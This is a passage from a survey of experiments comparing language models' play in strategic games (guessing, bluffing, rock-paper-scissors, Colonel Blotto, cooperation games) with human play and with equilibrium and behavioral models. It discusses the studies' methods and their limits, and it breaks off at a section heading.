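For Qwen and Nemotron, the equilibrium prediction of 50% for Row is closer to the actual share, but these models were not playing the equilibrium. As Column, they chose Left more than half the time at k = 8, where equilibrium predicts one time in eight. Their choices also depended heavily on the actions' labels. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W. A player that ignores payoffs will average about 50% over all versions of the prompt,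 which is also Row's equilibrium share.

The same problem appears at k = 2, where both players should randomise evenly. Gemma, reasoning in writing, chose the first action listed in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. It played Top half the time, as equilibrium predicts, only because Foster listed each action first equally often. A fair score has to compare the theories on each version of a prompt separately, because averaging across versions hides the effect of order.

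Foster's results at three base prizes also show the problem with treating λ as a fixed trait of a model. Multiplying every prize by ten leaves the equilibrium unchanged but makes Top's dollar advantage ten times as large. If a level-1 Row plays Top 65% of the time at a base prize of $10 and k = 8, the same λ per dollar implies 99.8% at $100. When Qwen answered immediately, it played Top 67% of the time at $100 and 65% over all three base prizes. On average, a tenfold increase in the base prize changed each model's share of Top by at most 4.4 percentage points. Quantal response can match this only if λ shrinks as the prizes grow, which amounts to players judging payoffs relative to each other. Foster notes that the scale of payoffs also has little systematic effect on people in similar games.

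### Knowing the equilibrium without playing it

The models' written reasoning does not fit neatly with the view that they are limited players. Foster read 68 replies in full. In all 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen and all 20 from Haiku, the model worked out the equilibrium mix, in a few cases incorrectly or incompletely, and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that it would toss a coin in equilibrium, then chose Top because it had to pick one action.

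Always choosing Top is less of a mistake than it looks, because if Column plays Left with probability 1/k, Top and Bottom give Row the same expected payoff. The reason to randomise is to keep a co-player from learning the pattern and exploiting it, and that danger is easy to overlook in a single game against a stranger. Some replies broke the tie in ways that no behavioral model here describes. Half of the sampled Haiku replies as Column chose Left because it could give the two players more money in total. The sample contained equal numbers of Left and Right choices, so it shows which reasons occur but not how common they are.

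Some replies also drew on the published experiment. At a base prize of $100, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its games as Row at k = 4 and 27% at k = 8. A model that recognises the game might recall how people played it as well as what theory recommends, so Gemini's high share of Top at k = 8 is poor evidence of level-1 thinking.

A separate task tested whether the models could carry out a mixed strategy. Foster told them to choose one letter with a given probability and the other letter otherwise, with no co-player and no prizes. When the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the likelier letter every time they reasoned before answering, and Luna and Nemotron nearly always did. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, made Qwen's immediate answers more varied, but no setting made the open models match the stated probabilities.

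Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. With it, they matched stated probabilities about as closely as random sampling allows. In the matching game, the result depended on whether they used the tool. Haiku used it in nearly every decision, and then played Top 49.7% and 55.0% of the time and Left 28.3% and 10.6% of the time. None of the four shares differs significantly from equilibrium. As Row at k = 8, Gemma used the tool in only 21 of 1,440 decisions and still played Top 99% of the time.

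Equilibrium therefore predicts Haiku's play better than any level-k model when the tool is available, and much worse when it isn't. The payoffs are the same in both conditions, so some of the behavior that level-k and quantal response explain in language models comes from difficulty choosing randomly, not from limited reasoning about co-players.

Foster also estimated how much a co-player could gain by studying half of a model's answers and best-responding to the other half. Without the tool, the co-player earned between 16% and 56% more than its equilibrium payoff. With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, but they were still 11% against Gemma and 14% against Nemotron.

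### Fitting a depth of reasoning to many games

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fitted behavioral models directly to the answers of 22 language models on 13 games. The games included purely competitive ones, stag hunts, prisoner's dilemmas, games in which one player moves first and games with hidden information. The language models ranged from small open ones to GPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

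They used truncated quantal response equilibrium, which joins the cognitive hierarchy to noisy choice. As in the cognitive hierarchy, τ is the average number of steps of reasoning. A player who takes k steps has the precision

λ(k) = γ · k,

where γ measures how strongly payoffs affect choices in that particular game. A player who takes no steps has a precision of 0 and chooses at random, and each further step brings both a better forecast of the co-players and less noise. Jia and colleagues treat τ as a model's reasoning ability and γ as the influence of the game's complexity. GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 led in most games, though smaller models matched or beat them in some.

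Jia and colleagues argue that equilibrium is a poor benchmark because it assumes the perfect rationality that a test of reasoning should measure. But their method does not test which theory predicts play better. Truncated quantal response equilibrium becomes Nash equilibrium as τ and γ both grow without limit, so it always fits the data used to estimate it at least as well as Nash equilibrium does. They also estimate τ and γ separately for each game, so the estimates make no predictions about games outside the fit. A fairer test would estimate each model's τ on 12 of the games and use it to predict play in the 13th.

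Separate estimates for each game have another weakness, which is that a game with only two actions may not contain enough information to separate τ from γ. If a model cooperates 20% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always pays 1 more, the theory fits this exactly with τ = 0.92, an average of about one step of reasoning, and a very large γ, because then everyone who reasons at all defects. It also fits exactly with τ = 1.5, an average of one and a half steps, and γ = 1.34. Games with more actions constrain the parameters better. One of the 13 games, from the work of Stahl and Wilson, was included because it separates levels of reasoning well.

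Kader and Lee tested six models on three games in which each depth of reasoning has a recognisable answer, asking each model for 100 independent answers per condition. The first is the two-thirds guessing game with 11 players. The second is a two-player guessing game in which the players have different targets. In the third, players ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their co-player.

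For the guessing game, Kader and Lee estimated what shares of a model's answers came from levels 0 to 4 and from a type that plays the equilibrium guess of 0. Each type guesses its own number with some noise. This method is fairer than comparing equilibrium with a model that contains it, because a player who always guessed 0 would be identified as an equilibrium player. But the shares were fitted to these same answers, so the estimates do not show whether the same mixture of types would predict play in a new game.

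The mixture also makes some deep but limited reasoners look like equilibrium players. It has no type between level 4, which guesses 9.9, and equilibrium, which guesses 0. A level-6 player guesses 4.4, which is closer to 0, so if the noise is the same size for every type, the method will tend to count that guess as equilibrium play.

Kader and Lee applied the same estimates to data from earlier experiments with people, who were mostly a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2, with very few equilibrium players. Gemini 1.5 was estimated at just under one step of reasoning in the cognitive hierarchy model, much like people. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet in thinking mode had the highest estimates, and so were closest to equilibrium in this game. Before the experiment, all six models had correctly answered questions about the rules and chosen the best response when told the other players' numbers. The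 low estimates for some models therefore point to how they forecast co-players or approached the task, rather than to an inability to calculate a best response.

Two further conditions could test whether these fits predict play in new settings. Kader and Lee also ran the game with targets of half and four-thirds of the average. With a target of four-thirds, the equilibrium is for everyone to pick 100, while level 1 guesses 66.7 and level 2 guesses 88.9. If a model's depth of reasoning is a stable trait, the shares of each level at two-thirds should predict the answers at four-thirds. In another condition, copies of a model played ten rounds, seeing the results after each. The models reached higher levels of reasoning with enough feedback, so a level that fits the first round cannot be expected to fit the tenth. This also counts against Teo's proposal that a model uses one level throughout.

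### When a plain rate beats every theory

Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran the most direct comparison of behavioral models and equilibrium on choices that were not used to fit the models. Their history of corrections also shows how such comparisons go wrong. Seven language models played 1,855 games against each other and against copies of themselves, and the main test used a bluffing game called Strategic Claim.

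Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and announces a claim that must be at least as high. A higher claim than the co-player's earns 3 points, and a tie earns 1. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. A challenger who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A challenger who disputes an honest claim loses 2, and the claimant gains 2.

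If a claim is a bluff with probability b, a challenge earns 4b − 2(1 − b) on average, which is 0 when b is one-third. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, every claim that a player might challenge is a bluff exactly one-third of the time. Players with a 1 claim 5 or 6, players with a 2 claim 3 or 4, and players with a 3 or more tell the truth, so two-thirds of players with a 3 or less bluff.

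The first version of the study, from March 2026, gave the equilibrium bluff rate for these players as 0.340 and reported that the models' play converged to within 4% of it. Both claims were wrong. The 0.340 was based on payoffs that differed from those in the game the models played, and the convergence came largely from empty answers. Some models used all 1,024 of their allowed tokens on hidden reasoning, and the program then silently entered an honest claim of 1 for them. For Kimi K2, it did this in 1,274 of 1,280 cases. In a control auction, the program instead entered half of the bidder's value, which is the equilibrium bid, so a model that had not answered appeared to play the equilibrium exactly.

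The corrected version covers the five models that gave usable answers in Strategic Claim. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted each theory to 70% of the games, scored it on the other 30% and repeated this for five random splits. They scored only whether a player with a 3 or less bluffed. The simplest competitor was a single number for each model, its bluff rate in the fitted games. The table gives the average log-likelihood on the remaining games, where −0.693 is the score of a coin toss:

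| Model | Bluff rate | Fitted rate | Constant rate of 2/3 | Quantal response | Equilibrium by secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.693 | −7.191 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.691 | −6.410 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.680 | −6.156 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.693 | −7.645 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.693 | −10.032 |

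Quantal response barely beat a coin toss for any model. The full equilibrium, which specifies whether a player bluffs at each secret number, did far worse, although allowing it an error rate of only one in a million exaggerates the margin. Its predictions matched the models' choices between 29% and 56% of the time, no better than guessing. The constant bluffing rate of two-thirds, which ignores the secret number, did as well as the fitted rate for Haiku and DeepSeek. Only those two models and Gemini 2.5 are near equilibrium, and only in how often they bluff overall. Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas in equilibrium players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3.

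Both kinds of theory do badly in this comparison, but its design favours the plain rate. The remaining 30% of games had the same rules and payoffs as the rest, so a rate that ignores payoffs could predict them. If the reward for catching a bluff rose from 4 to 10, a challenge would break even when one claim in six was a bluff, not one in three. Equilibrium would then predict less bluffing, but the fitted rate would stay the same. A theory should at least predict better than the plain rate before anyone calls a model a noisy best-responder.

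Quantal response was also at a disadvantage. Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ with a payoff formula left over from the first version. The formula pays players the number they claim, although the game does not. It also gives every player the same fixed rule for updating beliefs about the co-player, so the result is a noisy best response to assumed beliefs and not a true quantal response equilibrium. A poor score for this model does not rule out a quantal response model with the right payoffs.

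Their λ estimates show that the parameter can mean little by itself. In Strategic Claim, they ranged from 0.53 for Haiku to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini, and the two models that bluffed least had the highest values. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same models, every usable estimate was 0, which in the theory means choosing at random, but the models with usable answers cooperated between 85% and 99.5% of the time. The payoff formula on balance favoured defecting, and quantal response never gives the worse action a probability above one-half, so the highest cooperation rate it could predict was 50%.

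The estimates also depend on the temperature, because temperature enters the choice of each token in the same way that λ enters the choice of an action. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected all their main data at a temperature of 1 and could not separate the effect of temperature from that of λ. For these reasons, and because λ changes with the units of payoff, they withdrew the first version's comparison with human precision.

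Finally, neither equilibrium nor quantal response accounts for the effect of wording, because both use only the payoffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had GPT-4o-mini and Haiku each play Strategic Claim against copies of themselves under three descriptions of the same rules. Haiku bluffed 58% or 59% of the time under all three. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description, 67% under a formal one and 65% under one that gave only the payoffs. The cause of GPT-4o-mini's change is uncertain, because only the original description used the word "bluff" and only the other two showed the permitted range of claims in every round.

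## Is the play of language models human in its details?

Level-k and quantal response models can also describe players that behave unlike people. A program that always guessed 33 in the two-thirds game would be a perfect level-1 player, but it would not resemble a group of people, whose first guesses vary widely and whose later guesses fall once they see the results. A comparison with people therefore has to cover the average choice, the spread of choices across players and the change in choices over rounds.

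### Average play in two games

Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave language models 16 versions of the guessing game that earlier researchers had run with people. The versions differed in the number of players (2 to 24), the target and the type of co-player, such as first-year students, game theorists at a conference, or people feeling angry or sad. The prompt told the model that it belonged to the same group as its co-players and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. Five models from 2024 answered each version 50 times, in a new conversation each time.

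In various settings, every model except Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B guessed lower than people had. The models adjusted their guesses in the same directions as people do, for instance by guessing lower against more sophisticated co-players. But they did not settle on 0 in the two-player version, where a guess of 0 cannot lose.

The models guessed lower than first-year students, so they were not copying them exactly. Alekseenko and colleagues think that models expect more sophisticated co-players than people do. This can lead to guesses that are too low, since the best guess in Nagel's first round was about 25. The models' written reasons can also be confused. In one two-player game, GPT-4o mini worked out a target of 33.33, noted that beginners might guess high, and concluded that it should go lower, to 25. But high guesses raise the target, which is a reason to guess higher. Guessing 25 is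 still better than guessing 33, but only because the lower of two guesses always wins, and its reply did not include that reason.

The gap between models and people reverses in a less famous game. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, used the original two-player 11–20 game, in which asking for exactly one shekel less than the co-player earns 20 shekels on top of the amount requested. Asking for 20 is level 0, 19 is level 1, and so on. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy. Asking for 20 always earns 20, so every other request in the mix must also earn 20 on average. If p(x) is the probability that the co-player asks for x, then

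x + 20 · p(x + 1) = 20, so p(x + 1) = (20 − x)/20.

This gives 5% for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, and 25% each for 16 and 15.

In the original 11–20 game experiment, the typical request among the 108 people was 17, or level 3. Gao and colleagues ran eight models 1,000 times each in early 2024, and seven of them mostly requested 20 or 19. GPT-3.5 spread its requests over the whole range. So models played at a higher level than people in the guessing game but about two levels lower in the 11–20 game.

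Recall explains part of this. Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions of both games. The models were right 75% to 100% of the time for the guessing game and almost never for the 11–20 game. A model trained on the literature about guessing games can draw on the finding that deep reasoners guess low, but it has no such help with the 11–20 game.

The models' explanations show that a player who requests 20 may still be considering the co-player. Claude 3 Opus sometimes chose a high number out of fairness, to let the co-player earn more. Both Claude 3 models sometimes misread the rules and thought that the bonus went to the player who asked for one more. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, since most of those that Zhang and Sarkar tested did well on a modified version of the game.

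### A model that tracks people and one that tracks equilibrium

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, report a much closer match with average human play. They used 121 one-shot games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona. In each game, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The games differ only in S, which runs from 0 to 10, and T, which runs from 5 to 15.

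Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues, who ran the festival experiment, sorted the players into five types:

- 30% were envious and cooperated only if S was at least T, so that they could not end up behind the co-player.
- 21% were pessimists, who compared the worst outcomes and cooperated if S was above 5.
- 20% were optimists, who compared the best outcomes and cooperated if T was below 10.
- 17% always cooperated.
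- 12% followed no clear rule.

If we assume that players without a rule cooperate half the time, we can use the shares to predict a cooperation rate for any game. The table compares the predicted rates with the equilibrium that Cera Palatsi and colleagues use, which is the rate a population would settle at if half its members cooperated at the start.

| Game | S | T | Five human types | Equilibrium |
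|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony game (cooperating is always better) | 9 | 6 | 94% | 100% |
| Harmony game | 6 | 9 | 64% | 100% |
| Snowdrift game (best to do the opposite of the co-player) | 8 | 12 | 44% | 60% |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 8 | 43% | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 12 | 23% | 0% |

Equilibrium predicts the same play in both harmony games. The human types play them differently, because a cooperator who meets a defector in the second game gets 6 while the defector gets 9. Envy could explain less cooperation in the second game, but so could noisy best-responding, because cooperating gains 4 in the first game and only 1 in the second.

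Three small open models played each game 20 times. The next table shows how much their cooperation rates typically differed from people's and from equilibrium, in percentage points (the square root of the average squared difference).

| | Average cooperation | Gap from people | Gap from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | – | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 18 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 25 | 19 |
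| Mistral 7B | 72% | 30 | 43 |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 31 | – |

With 20 plays a game, chance produces a typical gap of up to 11 points, so Llama's 18-point gap is fairly small. Qwen's play is closer to equilibrium than to human play, but it is closer to human play than equilibrium is.

Llama's match with human play depended on how the researchers prompted it. When it had to answer with a single letter, it cooperated almost at random. The human pattern emerged as Cera Palatsi and colleagues let it reason at length, told it to group the outcomes by its own choice and compare the payoffs within each group, and had Qwen reject answers with faulty logic or arithmetic. They picked the prompt and filter that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least T, where cooperating is the sensible choice. They did not tune Llama to the human data, but the procedure still affects what the match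 means. According to the imitation argument, a copy of people keeps their mistakes, but here the likeness appeared after Qwen had rejected many mistaken answers. The instruction to compare payoffs within each choice may also have nudged Llama towards considering the best and worst outcomes, as the human optimists and pessimists do.

In early trials, models often defected to beat the co-player, even in harmony games, so the researchers told them that only their own points count. This probably made the models' play less human, because people of the most common type try not to fall behind the co-player.

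Llama and Qwen both learned from internet-scale text, most of it written by people, so the premises of the imitation argument hold for both. Yet they play differently, so those premises are not enough to predict whose play a model will resemble. Cera Palatsi and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen more game theory or may reason better about optimal strategies. Post-training could also explain the difference, because the researchers tested only instruction-tuned versions. The imitation argument could explain the result only after the fact, by supposing that Llama copies festival visitors while Qwen copies theorists. Running the same games on the base models would show whether the difference was already there after pretraining.

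Cera Palatsi and colleagues also had Llama play 320 games with values of S and T that the festival did not include, and they preregistered an experiment with human players to test Llama's predictions against those of equilibrium. Llama cannot have memorised human results for these games, so they are a better test of imitation than the original 121.

### The spread across players

The imitation view also predicts that one model's answers will contain a mix of player types like that found in a group of people. An average can hide whether they do. Suppose half of a group asks for 16 in the 11–20 game and half asks for 18. A model that always asks for 17 matches the group's average but never gives an answer that anyone in the group gave.

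Gao and colleagues therefore compared whole distributions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with the midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when they do not overlap, as in the example. All eight models differed from people by more than chance would explain. Some gave a single answer in more than 98% of sessions, while GPT-3.5 varied more than people did. Gao and colleagues had set the temperature to 0.5, which narrows the spread, but they saw approximately the same results at 1.

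Gao and colleagues then tried to make the models' answers more human. Telling models that they were human players, or giving them the demographic details of 143 real participants, did not reproduce the spread of human answers. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Letting GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 consult the original 11–20 article brought their answers closer to people's, but not close enough to match. Only GPT-4o gave answers statistically indistinguishable from people's, after the researchers had trained it on the choices and reasons published in that article. Because it had been trained on answers to the same game, this result is little evidence of how it would play a new one. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on a large body of human experimental data, gave varied answers but did not match the human distribution.

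Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in John Horton's experiments with a GPT-3 model, which divided money between two people. Without instructions, the model consistently picked the division with the largest total. To match people's choices, Horton had to instruct it to play as a made-up population of 52% selfish players, 32% who cared about the total and 15% who disliked inequality. If the model imitated people, it should have produced such a mixture without these instructions. Llama's match in the 121 games is also inconclusive, because each answer came from a fresh conversation. A 40% cooperation rate could come from a mixture of consistent types or from one type that chooses inconsistently. Asking for choices in several games within one conversation would help distinguish the two.

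Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, compared the variety of people's and models' strategies in a Colonel Blotto game. Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever sends more trips to a state wins it. The player with more states wins the match. A rival can beat any allocation by conceding the state that received the most trips and sending one extra trip to each of the other eight. This always fits the budget, because the largest of nine shares of 100 is at least 12 and the rival needs only eight extra trips. So players who all submit similar allocations are easy to beat.

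People submitted about 205 valid strategies to each of three tournaments. They took all ten top places both when each language model submitted one strategy and when models submitted as many strategies as people. Dagaev and colleagues found the models' allocations simpler and more stereotyped than people's. The human allocation that won two of the tournaments was 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips, which spreads effort over several states in no obvious pattern.

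Taking all of the top ten places overstates the gap in skill, because the best of 207 varied strategies will usually beat the best of 207 similar ones, even when the two groups are equally good on average. The human players were also volunteers recruited through YouTube and social networks, and over half worked or studied in science, technology or mathematics. The result is stronger evidence about variety than about the average person. People barely changed their allocations when models joined the tournament, whereas the models in the guessing games responded to a description of their co-players.

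*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) surveys earlier comparisons, including a market experiment in which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found less variety among models than among people. Among the imitation view's predictions, the one that models will reproduce the human mixture of types has fared worst.

### Three hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors

If models copy how people learn, the two should differ least in how their play changes over rounds. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed bots. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices, roughly one game each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the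 open model GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against every bot, or 90,000 choices per model. Their instructions were based on those given to people.

Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the player's previous move. A player who notices this rule can win about nine rounds in ten. For example, after playing Rock, the player should expect Paper and play Scissors, then expect Rock and play Paper. Other bots adapted, using patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one and counter it.

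Both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the bots' fixed patterns sooner. People eventually won at a similar rate. Neither people nor models did better than chance against the most complex fixed bot. Against the next two, the three stronger models beat chance but people did not. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long history. Against the two hardest adaptive bots, people and GPT OSS 120B did worse than random play, and the stronger models did only slightly better than random.

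To explain these results, Wang and colleagues searched for short computer programs that predict each player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash writes and revises candidate programs, starting from one that gives every move an equal chance, as equilibrium does. AlphaEvolve scored each program on the simplicity of its code and on how well it predicted games not used for fitting. For each player, the researchers then chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best.

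These programs predicted all five players' moves much better than equilibrium did. They also beat an economists' model of learning that Wang and colleagues had extended to remember the last two rounds, and they did at least as well as a neural network. All the programs forecast the co-player's next move and keep a running value for each of their own moves, based on what it has earned. They differ in how much they remember:

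| Player | Forecast of the co-player's next move | Values of own moves |
|---|---|---|
| People | Counts of each move (3 numbers) | After each pair of previous moves (27 numbers) |
| GPT OSS 120B | Counts of each move (3 numbers) | One per move (3 numbers) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Counts given the previous move (9 numbers) | After each pair of previous moves (27 numbers) |
| GPT-5.1 | A larger table (27 numbers) | After each pair of previous moves (27 numbers) |

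The human forecast is essentially the belief in fictitious play, a count of the co-player's past moves. This count can't predict a co-player who repeats Rock, Paper, Scissors in that order, because each move comes up a third of the time. Keeping a separate count for each previous move makes this co-player predictable, because Paper always follows Rock. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro also updates the values of moves it did not play, based on what they would have earned.

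None of the programs allows for a co-player who is also modeling the player, so Wang and colleagues classify every player, human or model, as level 1. This fits the weak results against the adaptive bots, which are also level-1 players. People and models therefore reason to the same depth here, but the stronger models keep a more detailed record of the co-player.

Wang and colleagues also fitted each player's program to the other players' moves. The programs for Gemini and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other model's moves almost as well as those of their own model. The human program predicted every model's moves worse than that model's own program did, and the models' programs predicted people's moves worse than the human program did. Wang and colleagues re-estimated the numerical settings, such as the amount of noise, for each fit, so the programs differ in structure and not just in settings.

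Some of the difference might come from pooling, because the human program has to describe 411 people with different habits, while each model's program describes repeated play by one model. If people track different patterns, a simple count could be the best summary of their average play, even if some of them kept detailed records. Wang and colleagues accept that their program describes average play and that expert players would probably look more sophisticated. They also don't claim that the programs show how people or models decide. The researchers disclose that they were employed by the company that makes Gemini, and a Gemini model wrote the programs, but scoring the programs on held-out games limits how much this could have biased the comparison.

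The evidence for the imitation view is mixed. People and models both learn from payoffs and predict what the co-player will do, and the programs for people, both Gemini models and GPT OSS 120B also include a tendency to repeat the previous move. But GPT-5.1 and the Gemini models adjust faster and use more information than people do, which they would not learn by copying average players.

### Learning from one game to the next

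Within a single game, a model can see the whole record of play. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* instead tests whether players improve from one game to the next. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) chose three board games in which the obvious move is often a mistake: Four in a Row, Othello on a 6×6 board, and a game in which the player builds walls to trap a cat. In Othello, for example, beginners tend to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few legal moves later.

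Guo and colleagues collected games from 32 graduate students with no recent experience of the game they played, and kept the data of 12 players for Four in a Row, 11 for Othello and 9 for the cat game. Each had played at least 11 games. In Four in a Row, all 12 chose the best move more often in their last three games than in their first three. In Othello, 10 of 11 made better choices in critical positions, and in the cat game all 9 got better at closing off escape routes.

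Four kinds of "self-evolving" agent then played 128 games of each type. These agents are language models with a system for learning from past games, for example by writing down lessons and consulting them later. Their gains were irregular and often faded. Agents wrote sensible advice, such as to preserve mobility in Othello, but did not follow it. Some also miscalculated where a piece would land in Four in a Row, which good advice does not fix.

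The result is consistent with the rock-paper-scissors experiment. A model can predict a bot by tallying recent moves from the text in front of it. Improving at Othello requires lessons that apply to new positions, and because the model's parameters don't change between games, it can carry those lessons forward only in its notes. People also learn between games without needing notes. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few participants and games. Guo and colleagues also deliberately left out models trained directly on the games, which may well have learned better than either group.

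### Predicting people and playing like them

A model might predict how people play without playing that way itself. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, tests the two abilities separately on more than 2,400 two-player games with two actions each. Twelve language models predicted from descriptions of the games what share of people chose each action. Larger models generally predicted better, but none did as well as a level-k model with quantal response, which has a few parameters fitted to human choices.

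The thesis then trained four instruction-tuned models on human choices. Their predictions improved, and when they played the games themselves, their play moved closer to both people's choices and equilibrium. But the models had only become less confident, by a similar amount in every game, and had not adapted to the payoffs.

For example, suppose a model chooses one action with 95% probability in every game, and that action is the equilibrium choice in 80% of games. People choose it 70% of the time in those games and 40% of the time in the others. If training lowers the model's probability to 70% in every game, its average squared error falls from 0.11 to 0.02 against people's choices and from 0.18 to 0.17 against equilibrium, even though the model has learned nothing about any particular game. A better average score after training on human data is therefore weak evidence that a model has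 acquired human strategic habits.

### The proposal that models lack a human correction

Teo, who elsewhere suggested that models retrieve one fixed level of reasoning, now offers a general account of these differences. Behavioral economists often describe human choice as a classical solution plus a correction. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* applies this to both kinds of player:

- human choice = classical solution + δ
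- model choice = classical solution.

The correction δ reflects people's limited ability to compute and their use of rules of thumb. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The classical solution is to accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the sum. An economist can explain these rejections by adding a fairness term. If a responder loses one unit of satisfaction for each unit by which an offer falls short of half, an offer of 2 out of 10 is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so rejecting it is better.

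According to Teo, a model avoids these limits in well-known games because it retrieves the solution from its training text. In a game with no published solution, it has to compute one, and its errors should not resemble people's. Reasoning models do compute, but Teo expects their errors to depend on computing budget and on how much text they can take in, not on who the co-player is.

Two results in Teo's survey of earlier comparisons fit this account poorly. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. GPT-3.5 was also more generous than people in a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give away. The classical solutions are to defect and to give nothing, so the model was further from them than people were, even though both games are very well known. Developers may have pushed the model in this direction through preference training,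 which Gao and colleagues found can make a model favour fairness.

Another problem is that Teo allows the classical solution to be level-k or quantal response equilibrium in games where Nash equilibrium is implausible as a description of behavior. Those models already contain much of the human correction, so a flexible choice of baseline could make δ small for people or large for models. The proposal is testable only if someone fixes the baseline for each game before looking at the data.

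Teo proposes four tests for telling a real correction from noise. The correction should vary with features of the game, such as the stakes or whether the co-player is identifiable. It should skew in the direction a known human bias predicts. In repeated games, human choices should depend on the player's own earlier choices even after controlling for the state of the game, while a model's should not. Human deviations should stay stable across at least five rewordings of the same game, while a model's should change.

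Existing results bear on two of these tests. The programs fitted to Gemini and GPT OSS 120B tend to repeat the previous move, which is the kind of dependence on past choices that Teo expects only of people, though a fitted program is not the statistical test that Teo specifies. The evidence on rewording is mixed. In the bluffing experiment by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, a new description of the rules changed one model's bluffing rate but not the other's.

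Teo names two findings that would refute the central claim. The first is that a model makes human-like corrections in a famous game under a plain prompt that does not ask for human behavior. The second is that a model's deviations look human in a new game, after a search has confirmed that the game's payoffs and names are absent from the major public sources of training text. Teo separately predicts that people's corrections should be larger against a named co-player than against an anonymous group, by at least half a standard deviation. A gap in the opposite direction would refute that prediction.

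Llama's play in the 121 festival games comes close to the first kind of refutation. Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts are famous games, the prompt used no personas, and Llama departed from equilibrium largely where people did. Teo could reply that the test used guided reasoning and filtering rather than a plain prompt alone. Repeating the games without them, in five wordings each, would address that objection, but Llama's answers to the simplest prompt were close to random, so the human pattern might disappear.

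## What post-training changes in measured play

Most of the comparisons between models and people used finished models, which had already been through several stages of training. So when Llama played the festival games more like people than Qwen did, it was unclear whether the difference arose in pretraining or later. Comparing one model before and after a single stage can answer such questions. If models learn strategic play by imitating people, the base model should play more like people than the later version.

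### What a clean comparison needs

The versions compared, before and after post-training, should come from the same pretrained model and get the same prompt and the same room to reason before they answer. The games should be unfamiliar, because post-training may only make a model better at recognising a famous game and giving its textbook answer. Results from people playing the same games are also needed to judge whether the model's play became more or less human.

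The measure matters too, because play can move towards equilibrium, towards higher payoffs or towards beating the co-player, and these are different things. The public goods game, which economists use to study cooperation in groups, shows how they come apart. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so a player who contributes c earns

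20 − c + 0.4 · (total contributions).

A contributed token costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4, so in a single round each player's best response is to contribute nothing, whatever the others do. In the only equilibrium, nobody contributes and each player earns 20. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32. If one contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free-rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Training that moved all four players from contributing 10 tokens to contributing none would bring them to equilibrium but cut each player's earnings from 26 to 20.

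### Base and tuned versions of one model family

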